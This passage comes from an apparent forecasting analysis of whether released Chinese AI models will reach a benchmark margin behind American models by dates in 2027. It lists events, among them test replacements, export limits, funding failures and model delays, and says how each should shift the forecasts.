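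If no released Chinese model is within the margin on 3 February, the March question resolves as No, whatever comes out in the following weeks. The equivalent dates for the later questions are 6 May and 5 November. News that GLM-5.5 or Moonshot's next model has been delayed past one of these dates should immediately lower the forecast for that question.

Several other events would justify a change:

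- If Artificial Analysis replaces a test, the forecast should start again from the gap on the new one.
- A binding limit on American models should raise the December figures. It should barely affect March, since models due by then are probably finished or nearly finished.
- A UK AISI result on hacking should move the cybersecurity forecast only a little, because the Cyber Index measures defence.
- Another first place for web pages should move the forecasts by a point at most.

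A failed funding round at a Chinese laboratory in February 2027 should lower the December forecasts more than the June ones. Interconnects predicts that money trouble will show in a laboratory's models three to nine months after it begins, so the effect could appear between May and November.
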